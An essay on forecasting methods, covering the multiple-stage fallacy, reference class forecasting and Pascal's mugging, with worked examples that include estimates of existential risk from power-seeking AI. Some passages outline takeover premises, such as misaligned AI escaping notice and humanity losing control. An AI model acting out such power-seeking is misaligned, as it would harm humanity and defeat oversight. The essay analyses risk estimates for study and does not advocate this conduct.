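In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In an extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that he got 2 percent by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage. (Six halves multiplied together give 1.6 percent.) He doubted Trump's chances in the late stages as well as the early ones, because he expected the party to go to great lengths to avoid nominating someone it found neither reliable nor electable.

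By March 2016 Trump had survived four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him a 74 percent chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25 percent for the two stages that were left. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used the case to name a mistake he had been warning people about for some time. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and arrives at a small number. Yudkowsky found three faults in the way people usually do this:

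- **They don't condition on the earlier steps.** Silver probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring. A Trump who had already survived four stages would have to be a stronger candidate than Silver believed. Yudkowsky thought that people who know the chain rule still make this mistake, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.
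- **They ignore other routes.** The outcome may not need every step on the list. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a reference site he wrote for, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had expected in the sixth.
- **They drift towards middling numbers.** People are reluctant to say 99 percent, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough steps. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance and a critic cuts it into 24 steps. The steps need an average probability of 99.6 percent to give the right answer, and a person who says 95 percent for each will get 29 percent.

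Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially likely to choose middling probabilities. The market's 74 percent meant something like a 90 percent chance that Trump would get the delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win the convention. A forecaster who gave those figures without a market price to support them would have sounded reckless. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to add stages.

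One nomination can't show that a method is bad, because 2 percent events sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also admitted that it was too late for him to register his disagreement in advance. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as saying that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". Even that higher estimate would have made Trump a long shot. Silver also had reasons for doubt besides the stages. According to Morris (2016) in *Fortune*, his team had compared Trump with earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whose support had been flimsy.

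The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence for Yudkowsky's diagnosis, because it existed before anyone knew who would be nominated. Silver could have been right to give Trump a low chance in August and still have been wrong about how likely Trump would be to win the nomination if he survived until March.

### Six steps in two possible worlds

To see how large the error can be, suppose a scenario needs six steps and the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each step has a 90 percent chance in a favourable world and a 10 percent chance in an unfavourable one. Within each world, the steps are independent.

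A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is will correctly give any single step, taken alone, a 50 percent chance. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent, the same as Silver's calculation. But the true probability of all six steps happening is the average of their probabilities in the two worlds. That probability is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, in the favourable world and one in a million in the unfavourable one. The average is about 27 percent, 17 times the 1.6 percent from simple multiplication.

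The chain rule gives the same result if the forecaster updates after each step. Each step is nine times as probable in the favourable world, so each one that happens multiplies the odds on that world by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1.

| Step | Chance if all earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 32.8% |
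| 5 | 90% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 90% | 26.6% |

After four steps have happened, the forecaster should give the last two an 81 percent chance of both happening, not 25 percent. The forecaster learns almost all of what there is to learn from the first two or three steps, and someone who estimates each later step by how hard it looks on its own will miss what the earlier steps showed.

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities can also make the answer too high, because one step can make later ones less likely. For example, an early AI disaster might frighten governments into strict controls, which would reduce the chances of the later steps of a takeover.

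### Kaufman's defence of the method

The case that Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" was Jeff Kaufman's, not Silver's. Kaufman's post *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) was about freezing people after death in the hope that someone can one day revive them. He had asked people he knew from LessWrong for the odds, and they guessed 1 in 2. Another acquaintance guessed less than 1 in a million, and nobody gave reasons. Kaufman decided he would pay the $300 a year if the odds were 1:33 or better, and then listed about thirty ways the plan could fail, from a mistake in the paperwork to a future ban on running people as computer programs.

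In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman answered each charge. He had conditioned on the earlier steps, as he had noted in a footnote to the original post. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed first. He had looked for other routes and found none that mattered. The most ordinary was reviving the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain, which he gave less than 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He did accept that his first version had drifted towards middling probabilities. It had so many categories marked "other" that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure for unlisted reasons, and he had fixed this in a later version. He had not been looking for a low number either. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had passed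 his threshold.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and said this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how much this could matter. On Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman's footnote shows that he asked the right question at each step, but not that he revised thirty numbers far enough.

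Not everyone who used the long list got a low answer. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman reported that he and five others filled in the same list and got odds of success ranging from 1:2 to 1:1500. The most important difference between his estimate and the others was over whether current methods preserve everything in the brain that matters. Kaufman gave a 95 percent chance that they don't, and the most optimistic participant gave 0 percent, which alone accounts for a factor of 20 between their totals. Two people who had compared only their totals wouldn't have known that they needed to discuss neuroscience. Kaufman had been more hopeful on this question until he read a comment on LessWrong.

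The way someone divides up the possibilities can still influence the total. In the LessWrong comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, readers discussed an experiment in which car mechanics judged the possible causes of a breakdown. One reader expected people to give a category a larger total when it was split into smaller ones. But as far as the discussion showed, nobody had compared the mechanics' answers with records of real breakdowns, so it is hard to say whether a short list makes people too relaxed or a long one makes them too worried.

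Kaufman thought the method was good in general. Companies use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, by estimating how many get through each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. It also makes people think through the steps of a plan, which helps counter the habit of expecting projects to go smoothly. The comparison is weaker for AI risk than for cryonics or sales, because a company can soon count how many visitors got through each step.

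He also had some support from experienced forecasters. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a discussion in which a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters had used the method "all the time" and that nobody had thought it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, but Yudkowsky offered little more evidence for his own view. He gave two examples, one of them disputed, and said he had never reasoned this way himself.

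Several readers rightly objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it let people dismiss an estimate just for having stages, without finding anything wrong with the numbers. The three faults are real, and the two-worlds calculation shows that the first can be enormous, but a critic still has to show that a particular estimate has one of them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he circulated as a draft in 2021. Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

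| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
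| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent, but Carlsmith didn't treat it as precise. When he used low and high values he found reasonable, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. The product is very sensitive to changing several of the six probabilities at once. For example, someone who gave 80 percent to each of the third, fourth and fifth premises, and otherwise agreed with him, would get 25 percent.

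Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises instead of six, and again got about 5 percent. Using fewer premises is a sensible check on middling probabilities, because it leaves less room for them to accumulate. He doubted that his result proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of six. How to divide a scenario into steps is partly a matter of taste. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which covers similar ground, includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

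The 5 percent also leaves out any catastrophe that happens without all six premises being true. Rohin Shah therefore called it a lower bound in the Alignment Newsletter, and said that Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for other routes. Shah put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, then about 4 percent after deciding that one of his numbers was too low. The similarity of the two estimates is only limited reassurance, because two people who use the same list will both miss whatever it leaves out.

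Members have argued about individual premises in the same way. One critic mocked the 80 percent figure, describing it as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Another member pointed out that the premise was narrower, since it concerned strong incentives to build one specific kind of system, and some other design might be more useful. But the same member thought AI could take over even if this premise failed. If so, multiplying by the 80 percent would be a mistake even if the figure itself was reasonable.

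In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought its 5 percent estimate was "much too low". He objected partly to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to split into steps. Carlsmith asked what has to go wrong for AI to destroy humanity's prospects, while Soares thought it more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive.

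The answer can depend on whether someone lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. Suppose they list six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and give each an 80 percent chance. The product is 26 percent, so catastrophe looks unlikely. If they instead list six things that must all go right and give each an 80 percent chance, survival comes out at 26 percent and catastrophe at 74 percent. The two estimates contradict each other, but a person who writes only one list won't notice. An optimist looking for the fault in a pessimist's argument can therefore check whether it relies on a long list of safeguards that all have to work.

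Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent a year later. Under his original figures, if the first two premises became certain and nothing else changed, the remaining four would give about 10 percent. That is the smallest update those figures allow, and the two-worlds example suggests checking whether the figures for the later premises should change too. Someone who had doubted the first two premises and then saw them come true would have to ask why they had been wrong, and whether the same mistake had affected their estimates for the other four.

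### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

A more recent argument began when a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He thought they were far too confident and listed five things that could prevent the catastrophe they predict. Two concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

| What could prevent it | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
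| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds AI agents far more capable than people | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting them down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog found this alarmingly high, but said he was very optimistic compared with people who had studied the subject.

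Max Harms, who researches alignment at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate had all three faults Yudkowsky had identified. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered the general charge by saying that he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He thought his case differed from Silver's because Trump would very likely survive the later stages if he survived the early ones, while a misaligned AI that had set off no alarms might still be unable to kill everyone. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs. Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but said that claiming to have conditioned on the earlier steps doesn't mean you have.

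Harms's best evidence came from the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gave for the third row. One reason for hope about sophisticated methods was that people can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours and punishes others. But the third stage only matters if the second has failed, in which case this kind of training has already been tried without success. Bentham's Bulldog also supported both stages by pointing out that people can read an AI's written reasoning for signs of a plot. Harms suggested merging the two rows, which would give a 91 percent chance that alignment succeeds one way or another. People may hesitate to give an estimate that high even if they are comfortable giving 70 percent for each stage.

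A reader then pointed out that Harms had taken a term for one training technique too literally, and that Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and admitted the mistake. If anything, the correction makes the overlap worse, because when more methods have already failed by the third stage, fewer are left to succeed there. If the failure of ordinary methods were a sign that alignment is hard, sophisticated methods might then fail 80 percent of the time instead of 30, and that change alone would raise the total from 2.6 to about 7 percent.

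Harms made a similar point about the last row. One reason to doubt that the AI could kill everyone was that it might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. But by that stage people have already failed to notice the danger or failed to stop it, so secrecy may no longer matter much.

Harms listed other routes to catastrophe: people using an aligned AI for mass murder, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence as AI outcompetes people. Bentham's Bulldog had given a separate estimate of about 8 percent for human extinction or disempowerment through other uses of AI. His 2.6 percent estimate covered only misalignment, so leaving out misuse was not an error, but a reader who took it for the total risk from AI would be badly misled.

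The charge about middling numbers was aimed at a remark that many steps are considerably uncertain if one stands back from the details. Harms replied with a parody showing how a probability that feels cautious for one step can produce an extreme result over the whole chain. In the parody, humanity must survive advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 gives survival that year a modest-sounding 99 percent chance. Doing this for every year gives a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

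Harms also multiplied steps when he disputed the 60 percent chance of a shutdown. He listed five things that would all have to happen: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quoted Bentham's Bulldog's remark that five steps with an 80 percent chance each give only about one in three. But a public that had noticed a frightening AI would be more likely to band together, and a coalition strong enough to win would be better placed to impose a ban, so Harms's product needs the same scrutiny as the one he was criticising.

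He proposed replacing the five stages with two: people might not build such an AI, and if they do, it might turn out fine. On the original numbers, Bentham's Bulldog would have to be 97 percent confident that the AI would turn out fine if built. Harms thought that anyone who gave less than a 5 percent chance of doom in that case was overconfident or uninformed. The two-stage version makes this disagreement clear but does little to explain it, while the five stages let Harms find the evidence that had been counted twice. It seems best to use both versions, and to worry if they give different answers.

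### A checklist for any product of probabilities

- **Read each number as a conditional one.** Before filling in a late step, write down the most likely explanation for the earlier ones having happened, and estimate the step in a world where that explanation is true.
- **Look for a hidden common cause.** If one unknown fact would make several steps easier or harder together, work out the total separately for each possibility and take the weighted average.
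- **Try to reach the outcome without each step in turn.** If it is possible, estimate that route and add it to the total, taking care not to count any future twice.
- **Merge the steps into two or three.** If the answer changes a lot, or if one of the merged numbers seems indefensible, the original list was probably hiding something.
- **Split the opposite outcome as well.** The chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100 percent.
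- **Check the reasons as well as the numbers.** An argument that supported one step can't support a later step that assumes it failed.
- **Change several numbers at once and give the range.** A total of 5 percent means something different if reasonable inputs could make it 1 or 40.
- **Record the steps that will resolve early.** When one of them happens or fails to happen, revise the later numbers too, and don't simply replace that step with 100 percent or zero.

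## Comparing a scenario with past cases

A forecaster can also judge a scenario by how similar cases turned out, without examining its steps. If 30 of the last 100 similar projects failed, a new one has roughly a 30 percent chance of failing, whatever its planners think. This is called reference class forecasting, and the reference class is the set of past cases. In its strict sense, the "outside view" means predicting this way. The "inside view" means predicting from the details of the case, such as the plan and the likely obstacles. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing an academic curriculum. To predict how long the team will take, a forecaster can study the team and its task or find out how long earlier teams took.

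Experiments support the outside view, but they involved students and shoppers, and their support is weaker than LessWrong's best-known summary of them suggests.

### Students and shoppers

People tend to finish their own work later than they expect, even when they know that their past projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* (2007) describes two findings about it, which he kept quoting for years. In the first, from *Inside the Planning Fallacy* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 2002), people who described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who were asked only when they would finish expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In the second, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before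 the deadline and finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

Yudkowsky advised people to ask how long similar projects had taken and to ignore whatever seemed special about the new one. He wrote that the answer would sound hideously long, but that it was true and people should accept it.

The shopping experiment shows that people become more optimistic when they picture the details, but it doesn't test this advice, because neither group had to predict from earlier Christmases. The same three psychologists had already run a more direct test, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They gave 123 psychology students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer secretly recorded when each student finished. Some students only predicted when they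 would finish. Others first described when they had finished similar assignments, and the experimenters told them to keep this in mind. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual habits, and wrote a plausible story in which that happened.

| | Prediction only | Recalled past assignments | Connected them to this one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
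| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average size of the error | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference by itself. Students who had just said that they usually finished about a day before a deadline still predicted that they would be early this time. When students connected the past to the present, their predictions were too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic, but the errors were as large as before.

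The students would have predicted less accurately if they had followed Yudkowsky's advice to the letter. On average, they said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which for a two-week deadline means finishing after 12.7 days. They had predicted 7.9 days and actually took 9.1, so their own predictions were 1.2 days too early, while predictions based on their past would have been 3.6 days too late. With a one-week deadline, their own predictions were off by 0.4 days, and those based on their past would have been off by 1.4. Buehler and colleagues concluded that the students were right to be more optimistic than their history suggested, but were too optimistic. The tutorial was a short task that counted as research participation, so it may have been less like ordinary coursework than it looked.

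The students' predictions also contained information that their past habits didn't. Predicted times had a correlation of 0.66 with actual times, while usual times had a correlation of only 0.19. In an earlier study in the same paper, students expected to hand in their theses after 34 days on average and took 55. Fewer than half had finished even by the date they gave for the worst case. But students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

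This suggests keeping the detailed forecast and correcting it by the usual error. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described some software teams that estimate each task as if nothing will go wrong, then multiply the estimate by the previous month's ratio of actual to estimated time. Nobody can apply this method to the end of the world, because it requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes, which software teams can easily keep.

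### Three lists and three answers

No AI system has ever taken over the world, so a forecaster who wants a frequency has to decide what else counts as similar. The forecaster also needs a way to handle outcomes that have never happened, because a raw frequency of zero out of five would mean that the outcome was impossible. The usual tool is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the outcome occurred in s of n past cases, then:

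chance of the outcome in the next case = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a student who was late with 8 of 10 essays has a 9 in 12, or 75 percent, chance of being late with the next. The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of the outcome, and that the forecaster thought every value of that chance equally probable before seeing any cases.

The formula follows from treating the unknown chance as a marker placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each past case is another random point on the line, and the outcome occurred if the point fell to the left of the marker. The n points and the marker divide the line into n + 2 gaps, and the next point is equally likely to fall in any of them. If s points fell to the left of the marker, s + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the chance that the outcome occurs in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

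Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. The counts below are invented for illustration, since there is no agreed list of cases for any of these classes.

| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Laplace's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions of doom | 50 | 0 | 1/52, or 2% |
| Transformative technologies, such as farming and steam power | 10 | 0 | 1/12, or 8% |
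| Arrivals of a more capable species, where a disaster means that its closest rival died out | 5 | 4 | 5/7, or 71% |

The answers range from odds of 1:51 to odds of 5:2. Under Bayes' rule, someone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 128, or 7 bits, to move from the lowest to the highest. Switching the comparison from doom predictions to species produces the same change without any new evidence.

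The counts are also easy to change. When none of n past cases ended in disaster, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2), so the result depends only on the length of the list. A historian who finds 1,000 failed prophecies gets 0.1 percent, while someone who can remember ten gets 8 percent. If the prophecies were of human extinction, the list could not include a fulfilled one, because nobody would have survived to record it. Thomas's defence of long records may not apply here, because it concerned a single hazard and a list of prophecies covers many. The result in the species row depends on which species are included. If someone included every animal that humans have met, and 20 out of 100 had died out, the result would fall from 71 to 21 percent.

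Averaging the three answers doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on the weights. A person who gives doom predictions 50 percent of the weight, technologies 30 percent and species 20 percent ends up at about 18 percent, and four fifths of that comes from the species row. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from doom predictions to species raises the average by 7 percentage points. To choose the weights, the person has to decide how much an advanced AI system would resemble a new species, which the table doesn't show.

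### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thought people should still start from past cases. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he complained that almost everyone who wrote about the singularity, an abrupt change that powerful AI might bring, did so by imagining the details. He looked instead at four earlier transitions to faster growth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

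An outside view can lead to a bold forecast. Economic growth sped up by a factor of between about 60 and 270 at each past transition, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson predicted a doubling time of a week to a month, and thought the next transition would be substantially overdue within a century.

Hanson argued that the groups that started each transition seemed to have gained less of an advantage over everyone else than those that started the one before. Britain began the industrial revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He warned readers to expect excuses for treating this transition as an exception, just as people had once explained why the old rules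 didn't apply to internet companies.

Four transitions are a small sample, and they aren't all changes in the growth of the same thing. When someone else later modelled economic transitions, Brian Holtz objected on LessWrong that the model relied on only two in human history. He also suspected that calling them "phase shifts" led people to believe in a law that might not exist. Ege Erdil replied that nobody could assume growth would continue at its present rate either, so forecasters needed some model. That is a fair reason to make the estimate, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the result.

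### Yudkowsky's barrel

Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of reasoning before Hanson's post, on a mailing list in 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he wrote that a real outside view is available when you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He warned that if you have to choose the relevant cases yourself, you will probably remember the ones that suit your thesis. His first response to Hanson was a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleep, so life must come from death, and our souls must survive in the underworld. Yudkowsky imagined Plato defending this argument as an outside view. Hanson answered in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best, and that inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable.

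In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which people compare the same scenario with different past cases and reach different conclusions. A LessWrong member called taw had dismissed the singularity by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had compared it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look foolish. He predicted that people would say afterwards that AI was like the origin of life if it suddenly took off, like farming if the whole economy sped up, and like a failed prophecy if nothing happened.

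Yudkowsky thought comparison with past cases worked in the student studies because predicting another assignment is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and much the same causes are at work in all of them. In his view, no proposed class of past cases meets these conditions for self-improving AI. He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Such predictions avoid false precision, but without a date they are hard to prove wrong.

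Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion. He had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and his side of their long debate in 2008 wasn't all about past growth. The book that collects the debate opens with his essay about toolmakers whose tools help improve one another, which is an argument about mechanism. He also thought that inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that the important question was how well people had tested the concepts they were using. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to know what those words left out and how well other people had done when they used them.

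He has kept up this complaint. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), as MinibearRex (2012) summarised it for LessWrong, he advised people not to invent concepts that apply only to distant things. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested concepts, and he suggests testing these on familiar examples.

Yudkowsky proposed instead removing the labels and listing the bare events. Someone would then have to argue directly from how fast farmers multiplied to what a self-improving program will do, and he thought the argument would sound weak. He and Hanson had a similar exchange about aliens. Hanson said the obvious outside view of meeting them was past contacts. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't project a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and so predict extremely peaceful aliens. He said Hanson already reasoned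 in much that way when he expected AI systems to trade with people.

Yudkowsky seems right that the planning studies don't support Hanson's estimate from four growth transitions. They don't support Yudkowsky's alternative either, because they never tested causal arguments about unprecedented events. Hanson is right to ask for a track record, because a theory of self-improvement that nobody has tested on familiar cases may be no more reliable than an estimate from four data points.

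### Kokotajlo's list

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, came to think that the words themselves were part of the trouble. Someone had told him that because nobody had ever seen AI take off, any attempt to understand it had to rely on the outside view. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to look at. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed what people had been calling by that name, going by his memory of hundreds of conversations:

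- forecasting from a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging the answers from several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting anything that sounds weird
- appealing to a "prior", which might be only a hunch.

His list for the inside view was just as mixed, and included detailed models, expert knowledge, vivid imagination and trust in a few respected people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would reach certain abilities was on both lists.

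Kokotajlo had once been enthusiastic about the outside view after reading about forecasting tournaments, and he still thought every method on both lists was sometimes appropriate. He objected that people credited the other methods with the good reputation of reference classes. Someone who says AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may only think it sounds like science fiction. He had the impression that perhaps only 20 percent of uses of the term involved a reference class. Simple trend extrapolation also has a record of beating individual forecasters, but that doesn't make distrust of weird ideas more reliable.

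Bias correction was his other main example. Suppose someone suspects that the community attracts people who expect powerful AI soon, and therefore moves their forecast to a later date. They choose the size of the shift by intuition, and probably haven't looked for biases in the other direction. The software teams who multiply their estimates by last month's ratio also correct a bias, but they have measured it.

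He recommended permanently dropping both terms and naming the method instead. He wanted people to say "analogy" when they had only a few cases or a loose resemblance, such as when they ask whether AI is more like a technology or a new intelligent species. By this standard, the technology and species rows in the table above are analogies, and Laplace's rule makes them look more rigorous than they are.

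A reviewer later praised the post and found the distinction very useful, but thought the ban went too far. The reviewer argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody concludes that we should stop saying them. Tabooing a word is supposed to remind people why they formed the concept, after which they can use the word again. The reviewer thought that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had usually made conversations worse, and that it would be enough to pause before using the term and to ask other people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this version sensible but stood by his own. Other people had told him that the slogan helped, so he suggested a poll to find out whether members were overusing it.

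Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth argument an outside view had overstated its strength, but kept using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". This reviewer thought that outside methods look for patterns, inside methods look for mechanisms, and neither is better by default. Keeping the terms seems preferable to banning them. Both sides were relying on their memories of conversations, and a ban wouldn't stop anyone from picking a convenient set of cases and calling the result reference class forecasting.

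### How to use past cases

1. Name the class and the outcome, and write down the rule for including a case before counting. "Transformative technologies" is too loose, because two people would make different lists. Then apply Yudkowsky's barrel test. If the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, call the comparison an analogy.

2. List the rival classes, including the one that your strongest critic would choose. It helps to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", a habit that one reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) admitted to not keeping up very diligently.

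3. Give the whole spread. If every reasonable class says that a building project has a 60 to 75 percent chance of running late, there may be little point in arguing further. If the answers run from 2 to 71 percent, past cases have settled very little, and a single number would hide that.

4. Say what in the mechanism justifies leaving the class, and by how much. One commenter on Hanson's post gave two reasons why AI might produce more inequality than farming or industry did. It could leave displaced workers with few other jobs to move to, and a company can keep code on its own server, while farming methods were hard to hide. Both are claims about how AI works that people can check. To guard against the excuses Hanson warned about, ask whether the planners of past projects could have given the same reason, and whether their projects ran late anyway.

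The last step can use Bayes' rule. Suppose one person starts from technologies, at odds of 1:11, and notes that AI systems can pursue goals of their own, which steam engines can't. If they think this feature is five times as likely in a technology that destroys its makers as in one that doesn't, their odds become 5:11, or 31 percent. Another person starts from species, at 5:2, and notes that people design AI systems and can test them before using them. If they think this is only a fifth as likely in cases that end in disaster, their odds become 1:2, or 33 percent. These factors are as invented as the counts, so the agreement is no evidence about AI. But if the two people had ended far apart, they could have discussed how much testing would help instead of arguing about whether AI is a technology or a species.

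## Weighing small probabilities of enormous losses

The standard way to decide how much to do about a possible disaster is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this method, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 lives matters as much as losing ten lives for certain. Engineers and insurers routinely reason this way. But when the possible loss is the whole future of humanity, even a minute probability can seem to justify any sacrifice, and LessWrong members have argued for years about when to stop relying on the calculation.

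### Pascal's mugging

The argument started with a thought experiment quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt, although the mugger's threat is finite.

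Almost nobody would pay, but it is hard to say why not. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky attributed the problem to the usual way of setting priors, a formal version of Occam's razor. A hypothesis that takes k bits to describe gets a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so each additional 20 bits makes it about a million times less probable. Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, for a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and the threat is to kill a googolplex of people, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Multiplying by the prior to get the expected number of deaths removes only about 301 of those zeros. The mugger can also make the number vastly bigger by adding a few symbols, which hardly lengthens the story.

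In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that the problem arises even without a mugger. Anyone who adds up the expected value of an action over every hypothesis will find that the more far-fetched ones, with their larger populations, contribute more and more, so the sum never converges. He also rejected the reply that the mugger might be just as likely to kill all those people because you paid, because nothing makes the two probabilities exactly equal, and with numbers this large the slightest difference would determine the choice.

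Some members prefer to cap how much any outcome can be worth, so that no mugger can promise enough. But a cap creates other problems. Suppose the value of a world with n happy people is 1 − 1/n². A person with these values would choose ten people for certain, worth 0.99, over a 90 percent chance of a vast population and a 10 percent chance of nobody, worth 0.9. Other formulas avoid this result, but with any cap, the difference between two enormous populations must eventually count for very little.

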